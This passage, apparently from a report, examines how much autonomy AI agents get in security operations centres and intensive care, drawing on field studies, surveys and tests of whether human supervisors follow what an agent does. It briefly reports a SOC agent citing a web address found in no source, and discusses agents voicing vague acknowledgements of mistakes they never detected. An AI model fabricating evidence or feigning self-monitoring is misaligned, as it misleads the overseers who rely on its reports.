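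A hospital's security team therefore gets conflicting advice about the ward workstation, because it is easy to reconnect but is used in a medical setting. Distinguishing the action from its consequences partly resolves the conflict. An analyst can reconnect the workstation in a minute, but can't undo the harm if a patient got the wrong dose in the meantime. When a security expert calls an isolation reversible, the hospital should check whether a nurse would agree.

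### What analysts did with a working agent

Field studies can show whether analysts behave as the managers imagined. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe 14 months in a university's SOC, where two doctoral students worked as analysts and built an AI agent for the team. The agent investigates alerts on its own. It searches the logs, identifies whose device is involved, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report that ends with a verdict and a recommended action. It can only read data, so it can't disable an account or even close a ticket. For anything that changes the network, it works at the level of decision support.

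Six experienced analysts used the agent on 108 tickets over the last months of the study. They kept at least part of its text on 91 per cent of tickets, but agreed with its verdict on only 67 per cent and kept its recommendation on 69 per cent. The last figure overstates how often they accepted a proposed action, because 38 of the drafts called the alert harmless and left nothing to reject. The analysts struck out the recommended action in 34 of the other 70 drafts, nearly half. In two of those 34 cases, somebody had already taken the action. The analysts never added a stronger action than the agent had proposed.

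An agent at a higher autonomy level could therefore have done up to 32 things that the analysts decided against. Nobody independently checked who was right, so the agent may not have been wrong every time. The analysts also chose which tickets to give it, so the rates could differ on the full queue. Still, these disagreements are good evidence that a team can find an agent's research very useful and not want it to act on its conclusions.

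Much of the disagreement came from local knowledge, as the managers had predicted. The agent was unsure about 26 alerts that the analysts closed as harmless, and 15 of these came from one detection rule about tunnels, which connect a private computer to the internet through an outside service. A tunnel might be alarming in a company, but the analysts knew that university students set them up all the time. Nobody had told the agent this. The managers tended to treat such context as something only humans can grasp, but a sentence in the agent's instructions might have settled most of the 15.

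Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, in *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, report on six months of similar fieldwork in a corporate SOC. One of their tools looks for computers whose security software has stopped reporting, works out how to fix the problem and drafts an email to the owner. A team member reviews the email before the tool sends it, even though sending an email is a far milder action than disconnecting a machine. Singh and colleagues, as summarised by Banstola and colleagues, followed 45 analysts for ten months and found that the analysts used language models mainly to make sense of data and made the decisions themselves.

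All of this is more cautious than what the managers said they would accept. The researchers built these tools to leave decisions to people, so the analysts could reject the agent's advice but couldn't let it act alone. The difference therefore doesn't show that analysts are more cautious than managers.

### What it costs to verify everything

One head of security summed up his attitude to AI as "never trust, and verify". Checking did catch mistakes in the university SOC. The agent once named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst discovered this by asking where the address came from.

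But checking takes time. The three analysts who used the university's agent most took a median of about 8, 10 and 21 minutes per ticket, from loading it into the agent to closing it. These figures include the agent's running time and any interruptions, so they overstate the time spent checking. Attackers take an average of 48 minutes to spread beyond the first machine they break into, according to a figure from the security company CrowdStrike cited in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a paper from the security training organisation SANS.

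An analyst can manage one request to isolate a machine at ten minutes a check, but a serious attack may set off several at once. If five requests arrive together and one analyst is on shift, she finishes the fifth after 50 minutes, when the average attacker has already moved on. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the agent noticed the break-in immediately. Sometimes the analyst also needs an answer from the person whose computer is involved. In the corporate SOC, an analyst named waiting for users to confirm suspicious activity as one of the job's "time sinks", and Hahn and colleagues saw such delays lead to accounts being locked over false alarms.

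Checking every alert is impractical. SANS calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each one.

Roch and colleagues recognise the problem and conclude that experts need to trust AI enough to stop checking all of its actions. This is true, but more trust doesn't make an agent more accurate. The experts' own approach to building trust is better because it ties the amount of checking to the agent's record. They would treat the AI like a new employee, starting it on unimportant tasks under close supervision and giving it more freedom as its results proved reliable.

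Checks can also become quicker. In the first four weeks, the university's analysts used the agent on only three tickets, partly because they didn't believe its written summaries of what it had looked up. One analyst repeated the searches by hand. The researchers then made the software attach screenshots of the original pages, and by the last four weeks the analysts were using the agent on 48 per cent of the SOC's tickets. Other improvements were made in the same period, so the increase can't be attributed to the screenshots alone, but Banstola and colleagues saw the biggest change in attitude right after adding them.

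The rule also leaves open when to verify. The agent can isolate a computer in the billing office first, and the analyst can check afterwards. If the agent was wrong, one person loses a few minutes' work. This level, execute and inform, satisfies "never trust, and verify" without giving the attacker extra time. It only works if a few minutes of mistaken isolation is tolerable, so the hospital might reasonably insist on checking first for the ward workstation and accept the delay.

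### How much autonomy SOCs allow in 2026

Good figures for how much autonomy SOCs allow are hard to find. The closest to an independent one comes from *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), where 7 per cent of security practitioners whose organisations use AI describe their deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight. SANS doesn't sell AI security agents, but Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which does. The question also covered how mature the deployment was, with answers ranging from "experimental" to "mission-critical". A team whose agent isolates laptops by itself but needs approval for everything else could easily have picked another answer, so 7 per cent probably understates how many SOCs let AI take some actions alone.

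Darktrace, which sells AI security tools, asked security professionals more directly in a 2026 survey. In its report *Chapter 3*, 14 per cent say AI in their SOC can act independently, including some remediation (fixing or containing a problem), 70 per cent say it can act with human approval, and 13 per cent say it only makes recommendations. The 14 per cent figure combines human veto, execute and inform, and full automation.

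Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* reports that 44 per cent of AI users let the AI recommend actions that a human then carries out, and 30 per cent let it carry out low-risk actions automatically. The difference between 14 and 30 per cent may come from who answered or from the wording, since it is easier to say yes to "low-risk actions" than to "high" autonomy. Neither company is a neutral judge of how much autonomy customers should give AI, but both surveys suggest that most SOCs don't let an agent act on the network without a human involved.

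Even figures for the use of AI vary widely. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79 per cent of 444 respondents use AI or machine learning tools but only 36 per cent have made them part of a defined workflow. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) covers a survey by another vendor, Flashpoint, in which only 25 per cent of security teams had actively deployed AI. Surveys might differ on whether an analyst who pastes logs into a chatbot counts as a user. The percentage of SOCs using AI is therefore weak evidence of how many have given an agent any authority.

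Practitioners' caution has some basis in experience. About two-thirds of respondents to Bromiley's survey said an AI security tool had pointed their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. When asked where they were confident in AI decisions without human involvement, 49 per cent chose classifying threats, 37 per cent chose incident response and only 30 per cent chose confirming that a threat is real. It is strange that more chose response than confirmation, because a response such as isolating a machine is only justified if the threat is real. If a hospital's analysts say they would let the agent respond alone, the hospital should ask whether they would also let it confirm threats alone.

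It should put the same questions to staff below management. In Darktrace's survey, 18 per cent of executives said that AI in their SOC had high autonomy, compared with 14 per cent of all respondents. The gap is small, but it suggests that some executives overestimate their agents' autonomy.

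## The levels clinicians and data scientists choose in intensive care

Most of the security experts whom Roch and colleagues interviewed were managers, who would rarely work alongside the agent. In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) included people closer to the work. They asked nurses and doctors in intensive care units (ICUs) how they would like to work with AI, and asked data scientists how much of the work it could do. Most of the data scientists expected AI to monitor patients by itself eventually. Clinicians and data scientists both wanted doctors to keep control of prescribing, and neither group wanted AI to talk with patients. They disagreed most about diagnosis.

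### Shifts, survey rounds and interviews

*AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, by Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, describes how the researchers first studied the work of ICU staff. Bienefeld, a work psychologist, observed 30 morning shifts in six units, taking notes from about five feet away. From her notes and hospital documents, the researchers identified six core tasks: monitoring patient data, documenting, analysing medical data, prescribing, diagnosing and interacting with patients. Two heads of ICU departments checked the analysis. Bienefeld did not observe night shifts, when nurses may have to wait longer for a doctor and might value an AI's help more.

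Nineteen data scientists from universities and healthcare technology companies then took part in a Delphi survey. They read a vignette about each task and picked the level of AI involvement that would be safe and effective, considering only what was technically feasible. In a separate question, they said whether AI *should* do the task, given social and ethical concerns. The researchers counted agreement above 70 per cent as consensus and stopped after the third round, when every task had reached it.

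Twenty-five physicians and 36 nurses gave interviews of 60 to 90 minutes instead of taking the survey. They discussed their hopes for AI, who should control it, and who should answer for its results. The clinicians' levels are the researchers' interpretation of these interviews, although the paper says that both clinicians and data scientists "chose" levels. There are no percentages for clinicians, so it is hard to say how closely they agreed with the data scientists.

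### Four levels on a scale of five

The survey's four levels describe how much humans and AI each contribute to doing a task well. The five-level scale used so far describes what the AI may do before a human responds, so the two scales match only roughly.

At level 1, AI can't significantly improve on what people do without it, which puts this level below decision support. At level 2, AI helps but the task always needs a human. This level covers both decision support, where a doctor might read a suggested dose and write the prescription herself, and human approval, where she might sign one the AI has drafted. At level 3, the AI could do the task alone, but human input makes it more reliable. At level 4, the AI works reliably without human input and people deal only with breakdowns. This level is full automation, or "execute and inform" if the AI reports what it has done.

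Level 3 is the hardest to translate because an expert who picks it could mean human approval, human veto, or execute and inform. Suppose an AI writes a note about a patient's night for the medical record. Under human approval, the note waits for the nurse's signature. Under human veto, it enters the record at seven o'clock unless she objects. Under execute and inform, it enters at once and she corrects it later. A hospital that wants to use the result still has to ask what should happen when the nurse is too busy to look.

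### The answers for each task

| Task | Level chosen | Agreement in round 1 | Agreement in round 3 | Said AI should be used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 63.6% | 72.7% | 92% |
| Documenting clinical information | 3 | 90.1% | 90.1% | 100% |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 81.8% | 100% | 92% |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | 2 | 81.8% | 90.1% | 92% |
| Diagnosing | 2 | 81.8% | 90.1% | 53% |
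| Interacting with patients | 1 | 90.1% | 90.1% | 0% |

The case for automating *monitoring* is that nobody can watch every reading from every patient all the time. One data scientist also thought the stakes were low, because if the system sometimes failed, "it's not that patients will die from this". That is hard to accept in intensive care, where a missed drop in blood pressure can kill. The clinicians wanted automation only if it was reliable enough to leave unsupervised. One nurse said she still had to do the monitoring herself with existing systems, so they were a "double effort" and left her less time for the patient. Monitoring is a narrower task than the label "level 4" suggests, because an AI that watches the readings and calls a nurse cannot change the ventilator settings.

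A senior physician described junior doctors sitting in the unit for hours after their shifts, doing office work. He hoped that AI would write the *documentation* and the doctors would only have to check it for errors. In more recent interviews for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), one participant warned that an AI writing patient histories straight into permanent records would make "terrible mistakes" if it did so often enough. The next doctor may rely on a wrong allergy entry without knowing where it came from, so having a human approve notes before they enter the record suits this task better than correcting them afterwards.

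*Analysing medical data* was the only task in the survey for which the experts all agreed on the level. Two experts switched to the majority view, but one seems to have changed their mind more about the definition than about AI. This expert still thought that AI could produce draft reports by itself, but moved from level 4 to level 3, reasoning that a human making sense of a report counts as "assistance". Clinicians liked the idea of early warnings, for example of delirium, that would let them act before it set in. Most wanted to decide for themselves whether to follow the advice.

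On prescribing, a junior doctor welcomed AI that would warn about drug interactions but said it would be "too dangerous" to let it start a therapy. One data scientist kept choosing level 3 through all three rounds, arguing that AI would take over gradually, as in self-driving cars. Splitting the task would make these positions easier to reconcile. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) splits the work of an agent that prepares patients' discharge. The agent may read the chart and compare medication lists without approval. It may draft discharge instructions for a clinician, but it may never sign the discharge or change a standing medication order.

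The data scientists largely agreed that AI could help with diagnosis, but 47 per cent thought it shouldn't. Some worried about bias and transparency. Others thought it would take away the core of a doctor's job, and one compared it to "messing with the Hippocratic oath". No clinician raised that concern about themselves. The data scientists had guessed wrong about what doctors would mind, which is a good reason to ask doctors directly. The clinicians all wanted AI to help, as long as they made the final decision, but they worried that it would treat every patient by the same standard. One nurse said that one patient feels fine with a blood pressure of 60 while another is flat on the floor.

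Both groups rejected AI for *interacting with patients* because they thought patients need human empathy. Several nurses and doctors hoped that AI would give them more time with patients. The study didn't include patients' views, and some patients might prefer an immediate answer from an AI to waiting an hour for a nurse at night.

The AI's autonomy level can also shift authority among staff. Nurses currently need a doctor's approval to give medication. A head of nurse education told the researchers that bedside nurses can sometimes clearly see what a patient needs but still have to wait. She would like them to be able to check with an AI and then act. This would give nurses more autonomy by letting them make a decision that now belongs to doctors. Bienefeld and colleagues note that it would require significant changes to nurses' training and responsibilities.

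### Nineteen experts and eleven answers

Most of the survey's percentages are impossible with 19 respondents. The figures 63.6, 72.7 and 81.8 per cent are 7, 8 and 9 out of 11. The paper also equates one expert with 9.1 per cent and two with 18.2 per cent, which is correct only if 11 people answered. The 90.1 per cent figure is probably a misprint for 90.9, which is 10 out of 11. On whether AI should be used, the paper gives "all but one" as 92 per cent, which fits 12 or 13 people, while the 53 to 47 split on diagnosis fits all 19. The paper reports that nobody dropped out and doesn't explain the mismatch.

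This matters most for monitoring, the only task for which the experts chose full automation. If eleven people answered, consensus required eight of them. Seven chose level 4 in the first two rounds and eight (72.7 per cent) in the third, so the consensus depends on one person changing their mind. The experts' reasons are still informative, but the vote is weak evidence that the field agrees.

### When staff can't control the system

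Bienefeld and colleagues also propose a rule for AI that staff cannot interpret, predict and control. If the AI is less reliable than a human, the hospital should go down to level 1 or make someone other than the clinician accountable. If it is at least as reliable as a human, the hospital should consider going up to level 4 and letting it work alone. Levels 2 and 3 are mainly for systems that staff can understand and steer. The clinicians said they didn't need to know how the algorithm works as long as they could interpret its results, just as people drive without understanding the engine.

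There is a good argument for giving a system more autonomy because people can't control it. Suppose an AI assesses 100 patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and gets five wrong, while a doctor working alone would get ten wrong. The doctor has to approve each of the AI's verdicts but can't see the reasons for them, so she can't tell which five are wrong. If she replaces ten verdicts, chosen more or less at random, with her own, she will on average remove half a mistake and add one. Her review raises the total from 5 to 5.5 mistakes, and the patients wait longer.

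Time pressure can make review even worse. An April 2026 article in The Pathologist describes an experiment in which some pathologists followed wrong advice from an AI. Those who did so under time pressure ended up further from the correct answer.

One serious problem with the rule is its reliability threshold. The paper's flowchart recommends level 4 when reliability is "near perfect", but its list of recommendations equates that with "human-level or above". If doctors miss a condition in one patient out of five, an AI that does the same is at human level but nowhere near perfect.

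The rule also gives far too much weight to small differences in reliability. Suppose nurses make five mistakes per 100 cases on some task and an AI makes six. Under the rule, the hospital should not use the AI, but if an update lowers the AI's mistakes to five per 100, it may work alone. In a test of 200 cases, this is the difference between twelve mistakes and ten, which could easily be chance.

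Level 4 relies on people to step in when the AI fails, but the rule would assign this level to systems that staff can't interpret or control. Staff would therefore be poorly placed to rescue the patient. Bainbridge described this problem in process plants. It is more severe for an AI that calculates doses from data a nurse never sees than for a monitoring system, because a nurse who doubts the monitoring system can look at the patient.

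The researchers derived the rule from their results and earlier theory about work systems, but they haven't tested it. An approval step that catches no mistakes doesn't protect anyone, but the hospital doesn't therefore have to choose between using no AI and letting it act alone. It could improve the information on the doctor's screen, or let the AI act only where a mistake is easy to reverse.

### Who is accountable

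One data scientist argued that AI will never be ready to prescribe without a human because it can't take legal liability. Both groups in the study thought that clinicians should control and be responsible for the AI's results at levels 2 and 3. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, takes the same view of clinicians who review and endorse an AI's output, but argues that the situation is fundamentally different when no review is required before the output leads to treatment.

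A clinician can review an AI's output without being able to judge it. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, warn that frontline clinicians may become "liability sinks", absorbing all the liability for harm that an AI largely caused. They object only to holding doctors liable for outputs they don't understand well enough to evaluate. *Ethics in conversation* (2023) raises a similar worry about Dora, an autonomous voice agent that talks with patients. It calls the clinician a possible "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact in a crash.

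Bienefeld and colleagues would move legal responsibility to another party, such as the AI's provider, when clinicians can't have full control. This is fairer to the doctor and gives the provider a reason to fix the system. But their flowchart also allows level 2 or 3 for an AI that is neither highly reliable nor interpretable, as long as someone other than the user is accountable. Moving responsibility in that case would better protect the doctor from a lawsuit without reducing the patient's risk of a wrong dose.

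Accountability can also distort the choice of level in the other direction. A hospital may prefer human approval because the person who signs takes the blame. It can guard against this by writing down what the reviewer should check, what information she needs and how many minutes the review takes. If nobody can specify these things, the patient gains little from the approval.

### Letting AI decide for some patients only

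Jia and colleagues propose letting the AI decide alone for a defined subset of patients, while clinicians handle the rest with or without its help. This would be an alternative to having the AI decide every case alone or having a human check everything. The autonomy level would then depend on the patient's case as well as the task.

Six factors determine where a case goes, starting with the type of task. Jia and colleagues think image reading is more suitable than intensive care because it depends less on a patient's wider circumstances. In intensive care, conditions vary and treatment needs constant adjustment. Designers also consider the clinical context, how critical the decision is, how confident the AI is, and where AI and humans each tend to go wrong. Confidence isn't enough on its own, because AI systems are often confident when they are wrong and a cancer diagnosis deserves a doctor's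 attention however confident the AI is.

Their example is COBIx, an AI tool that examines tissue samples from the large bowel. Between 30 and 40 per cent of these samples are normal, and a pathologist has to look at all of them. Under the proposal, the process would go as follows:

1. The system accepts only samples of the right tissue from adults, on slides of good quality. Everything else goes to a pathologist.
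2. A patient who has had a transplant also goes to a pathologist if doctors suspect a rare complication that COBIx can't detect.
3. COBIx classifies the remaining samples as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal. Even a small area of cancer counts as abnormal.
4. If COBIx is confident that a sample is normal, and the doctor who took it also saw nothing wrong in the bowel, the system issues the report without a pathologist.
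5. If that doctor did see something wrong, a pathologist reviews the sample, however confident COBIx is.
6. A pathologist also reviews every abnormal or uncertain result. For confident abnormal results the AI's opinion is on screen, and for uncertain ones the pathologist can ask for it.

The fourth and fifth steps are the best part of the design because they check the AI's verdict against separate evidence, namely what a doctor saw through a camera inside the patient. A second look at the same slide might repeat the AI's mistake. The confidence threshold would still have to be high. Jia and colleagues explain that a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and a hospital could hardly send out normal reports if one in ten were wrong.

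The savings could be smaller than they look, because normal samples are probably the quickest to read. Suppose the AI reports 250 of 1,000 samples alone, and a pathologist would have spent two minutes on each of those and eight minutes on each of the rest. The AI would then handle a quarter of the cases but save only about 8 per cent of the reading time. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also note that trainees learn from simple cases, and that a pathologist who rarely sees normal tissue may start to find disease where there is none.

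The workflow is a proposal, and two of Jia's co-authors founded Histofy, a pathology AI company. But some experimental evidence supports giving AI narrow decisions. MDedge's *Autonomous AI Outperforms Humans in Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps* covers a randomised trial in which AI alone judged tiny growths in the bowel about as accurately as doctors with AI assistance. The headline therefore overstates the accuracy result, though AI alone did better at matching the follow-up intervals that laboratory analysis would have recommended.

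The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a device for autonomous use in 2018, before Jia and colleagues wrote that regulators had approved none. The device, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and decides whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. No clinician has to interpret the image first. The authorisation fits most of the criteria above: the task is reading an image, the patients are adults with diabetes, and those with a positive result are referred to a human specialist. The main danger is a missed case, because that patient goes home until the next screening.

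### Whether the answers still hold

One reason the data scientists gave for keeping humans in charge of diagnosis was that AI was "far too narrow" for it. They said this no later than June 2023, when *Human-AI Teaming in the ICU* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2023) first reported their answers, and it is now out of date. In October 2026, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) presented MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work like a panel of doctors, asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard published cases, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

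These results also weaken an argument in *Beyond autonomy*, a journal article that favours AI teammates over autonomous AI doctors. The article cites a Stanford study in which combining the best individual agents lowered diagnostic accuracy from 77.4 to 67.7 per cent. Microsoft's system also combines agents, and it did far better than the doctors.

A hospital that applied the reliability rule literally might now let such a system diagnose alone, at least if staff couldn't interpret or control it and nobody had ethical objections. But whether the system is "human-level" depends on which humans the hospital compares it with, and the test left out the specialists and teams who usually handle cases this hard. The test was also a simulation and, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft plans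 to study the system with real patients at a Boston hospital. For now, the figures make it hard to defend keeping AI out of diagnosis altogether, as 47 per cent of the data scientists wanted, but they don't justify removing the doctor.

Hospital attitudes to AI seem to have changed less than the technology. In early 2026, interviewees in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* still wanted AI to work within tight limits, and one said, "we don't like autonomy here". Another noted that the European Union had approved only one medical device built on a large language model, which answers questions under a clinician's direct oversight.

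This may partly be inertia, but several of the clinicians' reasons didn't depend on how often AI gets the diagnosis right. The nurse who worried about standardised treatment wanted someone to notice when a patient doesn't fit the norm, and a score on published cases doesn't measure whether the AI would notice. Others objected to AI talking with patients because they thought comforting people was a human's job. When a hospital repeats these questions for a new system, it should ask each person what evidence would change their answer. A doctor who wants fewer missed diagnoses can look at test results, but one who wants to understand each recommendation needs to try the system on her own patients.

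## Checking whether people can follow what the agent is doing

Bienefeld and colleagues interviewed intensive-care clinicians, who wanted to be able to interpret an AI's results. But people can be wrong about how well they follow an AI. An analyst may feel that she has kept up with the agent all night but be unable to name the machines it disconnected. If a hospital relies on her to stop the agent's mistakes, it should test what she knows as well as ask her how well she is following.

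### Awareness of the work, of the agent and by the agent

The National Academies committee distinguishes awareness of the task, of a teammate and of oneself, in both people and AI. A designer can use this distinction to check whether the person knows the state of the work and what the agent is doing, and whether the agent has an accurate picture of the situation.

Suppose the agent has just disconnected the ward workstation. The analyst knows the state of the work if she knows that the screen is off and that the nurses need it at six. She knows what the agent is doing if she can say that it cut the connection, why, and that it is about to do the same to the machine next door. The agent grasps the situation if it takes into account that this is the ward's only screen, and if it can tell when a task is beyond its abilities. The committee calls this last ability AI self-awareness, by which it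 means only tracking one's own performance and limits, without implying consciousness.

These can fail separately. The analyst might know the wards thoroughly but have no idea what the agent did in the past hour. She might also follow every step the agent takes while it works from an outdated list of the hospital's computers.

The committee judges a team's awareness by whether each member knows what their own responsibilities require. The nurse needs to know that the screen will go dark, even if the analyst already knows, but she doesn't need the details of the network traffic.

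### Ratings, factual questions and planted errors

The easiest measure is a self-rating, such as asking the analyst after her shift how aware she felt of the agent's actions. But she can't report what she missed, her memory fades, and she may feel she understood the shift well just because it ended well.

In Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers use factual questions to test how well people follow a situation. The researcher runs the work in a simulator, freezes it at moments the participant can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions whose answers the simulator has on record. The hospital could ask the analyst which ward machines are offline, why the agent disconnected the last one, and what the agent will do in the next five minutes if nobody intervenes. These questions test, in order, whether the analyst perceives the current situation,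 understands it and can predict what will happen next.

Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, used the technique with 60 people who each flew a simulated aircraft alongside one flown by an AI, looking for hostile targets. The researchers paused the game every minute to ask questions such as where both aircraft were and how much damage they had taken, for a total of 48 questions per person. A separate quiz asked what the AI would do in a given scene, such as whether it would head for a single nearby target or a distant cluster. The quiz is useful because someone can know where an agent is without knowing where it will go next.

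In interviews afterwards, 23 participants said that understanding how the AI chose its targets and routes helped them anticipate its actions. Most found the formulas behind those choices too complex to use during play. A hospital should therefore test whether analysts can predict what the agent will do, and needn't worry much about whether they can describe its algorithm.

SAGAT has its own weaknesses. Nobody can freeze a real attack, so the hospital needs a simulation or a replay of a past one. The questions cover only what the researchers thought to ask, and they can reveal what is being tested. After one question about ward screens, the analyst will probably start watching them.

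The researcher can also plant an error by making the simulated agent do something wrong, such as disconnecting a healthy pharmacy computer, and record whether the analyst notices and how long she takes. This comes closest to measuring the catch rate, which is what the hospital ultimately cares about. But an analyst who doesn't react may have missed the error or may have seen it and thought it harmless, so the researcher has to ask her afterwards. Too many planted errors also make people more suspicious than they would be on a normal night.

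It is worth using more than one measure, because an analyst can be fully aware of what is happening and still choose badly. The National Academies committee cites a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance, but a count of favourable studies doesn't show how strong the link is. In *The validity of situation awareness for performance*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) note concerns that awareness may leave out too much of what drives performance.

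The test should also match the workload of the job. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose in an experiment where people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. An analyst who answers every question correctly on a quiet afternoon may do much worse with forty alerts open.

The following scores are invented, but they show how far a self-rating can be from what somebody knows.

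| Analyst | Self-rated awareness (1–5) | Questions about the wards (of 20) | Questions about the agent (of 20) | Planted errors noticed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| B | 3.1 | 16 | 17 | 4 |
| C | 4.5 | 17 | 16 | 4 |

A is the one who needs help, but if the hospital had only the self-ratings, it would leave her and C to supervise the agent and send B for training. A knows the wards as well as anyone, which may be why she rates herself highly, but she has lost track of what the agent is doing. Adding up her answers would hide this, because 25 out of 40 looks like middling awareness of everything. She needs a clearer view of the agent's actions, not more training on the hospital's layout.

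### An experiment on explanations

The obvious way to help A is to have the agent explain itself. Hauptman and colleagues tested this with 44 people, most of whom had some IT experience. Each participant set up a small computer network in a simulator with an AI teammate, which was actually a researcher following a script. The participant moved the cables, while the teammate configured the devices and communicated by chat.

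For some participants, the AI asked permission before every action (human approval). For the others, it announced what it would do and went ahead (closest to execute and inform). Everyone did the exercise twice. In one round, the AI reported only when it was starting and finishing a task. In the other, it also showed the commands it was using and explained why.

Participants rated their trust from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The average was 1.77 when the AI explained more and 1.96 when it explained less. If explanations made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 25 (p = 0.04). Participants also rated the AI as less competent when it explained more. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that the fuller explanations reduced trust, perhaps because the extra messages distracted people and made the AI seem less independent.

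There is good reason to doubt the direction of this result. On the stated scale, an average below 2 means that participants disagreed fairly firmly that the AI was trustworthy. They apparently did so in both conditions, even though the AI was doing a beginner's task with a human expert behind it. The averages would make more sense if the survey had stored the answers in reverse, with 1 for "strongly agree". Participants would then have trusted the AI a great deal, and more when it explained itself. The paper doesn't settle this. Until somebody checks the raw answers, a designer shouldn't cut back explanations because of this experiment.

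The paper also contradicts itself about autonomy and competence. It correctly reports that the autonomy level had no significant effect on how competent the AI seemed (p = 0.23), but the next paragraph incorrectly calls the more autonomous AI "significantly more competent".

Neither autonomy nor explanation significantly affected how aware people felt of the AI's actions or how well they felt they understood them. This doesn't show that people followed the AI equally well in every condition, because they rated only one statement about awareness and one about understanding, and analyst A would have agreed with both. The result closest to significance was that awareness scores were higher with the more autonomous AI (p = 0.08). If the scale was reversed, those scores would suggest that people felt less aware when the AI didn't ask permission.

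### When the agent should explain

In the design sessions that followed, twelve of the participants discussed an agent on a university's IT help team. Almost all rejected a simple rule that ties the amount of explanation to the autonomy level. They wanted the agent to explain more when an action was risky, complex or new to the person, and to stop repeating what people already knew. They were more interested in the agent's reasoning and data than in a list of its steps. They also wanted to see how confident it was, and one participant suggested letting it act alone above a set level of confidence and report the outcome. That would work only if the agent was reliably less confident when it was wrong.

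The exception was written records, which participants thought should increase with autonomy because somebody may have to work out later what the agent did and why. They wanted these records in the team's existing ticketing system. Hauptman and colleagues therefore recommend a higher autonomy level for an agent that can leave lasting written explanations than for one that can only chat on a machine cut off from the network.

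Records help an investigation, but they are a weak reason to raise the agent's autonomy level when harm comes quickly. An analyst who reads the ticket at eight is too late for the six o'clock medication round. For the ward workstation, the agent should first give her the few facts she needs to judge the action: this is the ward's only screen, the round starts at six, and the agent is about 70 per cent sure of an infection. It can put the other details in the ticket.

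### An agent that seems to notice its own mistakes

People also judge whether the agent knows what it is doing, and they are easily swayed by how it behaves after a mistake. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people each solved six puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place the pieces. The robot failed by design in three of the puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if holding it.

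After a failure, the robot responded in one of three ways. It could say nothing. It could say that something might have gone wrong and ask the person to fix any problem. Or it could name the failure, apologise, and correct any misplaced or dropped piece itself.

Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the robot's first failure. When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to grip it, people trusted it significantly more if it acknowledged the problem. When it froze, acknowledgement made no reliable difference, and some participants had thought the robot was thinking. Vague acknowledgements raised trust about as much as precise ones, and the difference was not significant.

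This last result should worry designers because the robot hadn't detected any mistakes; the researchers had programmed both its failures and its remarks. The vague message was the same after every kind of failure, so a robot that couldn't detect mistakes could play it after every move. The message was still somewhat useful because it prompted people to check, whereas the silent robot left some of them unsure whether to step in. But a real agent can acknowledge only the mistakes it detects. If the hospital's agent regularly apologises for small slips, the analyst may start to treat its silence as a sign that all is well.

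The hospital can test whether an agent is aware of its mistakes by comparing the doubts it expresses with what happened. Suppose the agent disconnects 100 machines and is wrong about 30. If it expressed doubt about 24 of the 30 mistakes and only 7 of the 70 correct decisions, the analyst can use its doubts to choose which decisions to check. If it expressed doubt about 9 of the mistakes and 21 of the correct decisions, it was doubtful 30 per cent of the time in both cases, so its doubts don't help the analyst find mistakes, even if they sound thoughtful.

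The hospital can test the agent's understanding of the wards in a similar way. It can start by asking the agent which wards have a second screen, but an agent may answer correctly and still ignore that information when it acts. A better test is to run the same simulated attack twice, once with a second screen on the ward and once without, and see whether the agent behaves differently.

### Does awareness fall as autonomy rises?

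Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people less able to take over when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call a version of this idea the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Their 2014 meta-analysis covered 18 experiments that compared two or more degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the system functioned, but they were less aware of what was going on and, when the system failed, performed worse.

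Awareness fell with more automation in five of the eleven experiments that measured it, stayed the same in four and rose in two. The average decline was only just statistically significant. The researchers counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness, so the result partly reflects people's actions rather than their awareness.

The damage seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. On the five-level scale, an agent can make that change while remaining within decision support, by recommending isolation instead of just showing the suspicious traffic. The finding would be important if it held up, but the figure for how badly people coped after a breakdown apparently came from only two experiments.

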